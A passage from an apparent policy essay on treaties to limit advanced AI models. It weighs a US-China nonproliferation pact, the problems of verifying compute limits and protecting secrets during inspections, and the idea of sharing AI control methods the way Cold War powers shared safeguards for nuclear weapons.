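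He proposes that the two countries use their joint lead to prevent others from getting models as powerful as Mythos, much as the nuclear powers tried from the late 1960s to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also wants a binding agreement among AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

Ferguson's account of China's interest is open to doubt. Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan even though the Soviet Union was behind, and Germany refused to make its naval inferiority permanent. A weaker state may want protection from attack and still refuse a treaty that stops it from catching up. The treaty would have to offer China something in return, such as access to better chips, but Washington regards its control of chips as a main source of its lead.

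An agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous models from everyone else seems more promising, because it would not freeze the balance between them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, four years before they first agreed to limit their own long-range missiles. But China would give up more, since it relies on open models to win users abroad and could no longer release its best ones. There is also little time, since Anthropic estimates that models like Mythos would be widely available within 18 months at most.

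### Whether anyone could check

Rendall and colleagues see verification as a central problem for a treaty limiting AI. Each government would need to know whether its rivals were complying, but governments might refuse the inspections needed to find out. Since the largest AI projects are hard to hide, a treaty could start by limiting the computing power used to train a model.

Better methods would gradually weaken such a limit. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 100 units of computing to train today would take 12.5 units three years from now. Inspectors would then have to find projects an eighth as large. Rendall and colleagues expect that such improvements will eventually allow people to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. The Washington treaty did not have this problem, because a small boat could not carry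 the guns of a 35,000-ton battleship.

Inspections could also help the country that is behind catch up. Chinese inspectors might need to see an American company's code and results to be sure that it was not training a forbidden model, and this could teach them how to build one. Amodei's evaluators would have similar access, but a company can choose evaluators it trusts and sue them if they reveal its secrets. It could do little to stop a foreign government from using what its inspectors learned.

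These objections count against a treaty that depends on detailed inspection, but less against cooperation on safety, because no country would benefit if its rival lost control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They suggest that countries share methods for controlling AI in the same way. Some of those methods might also make a rival's AI more useful, so governments would have to choose what to share. But an American government could begin without a treaty or trusting China to do anything in return.
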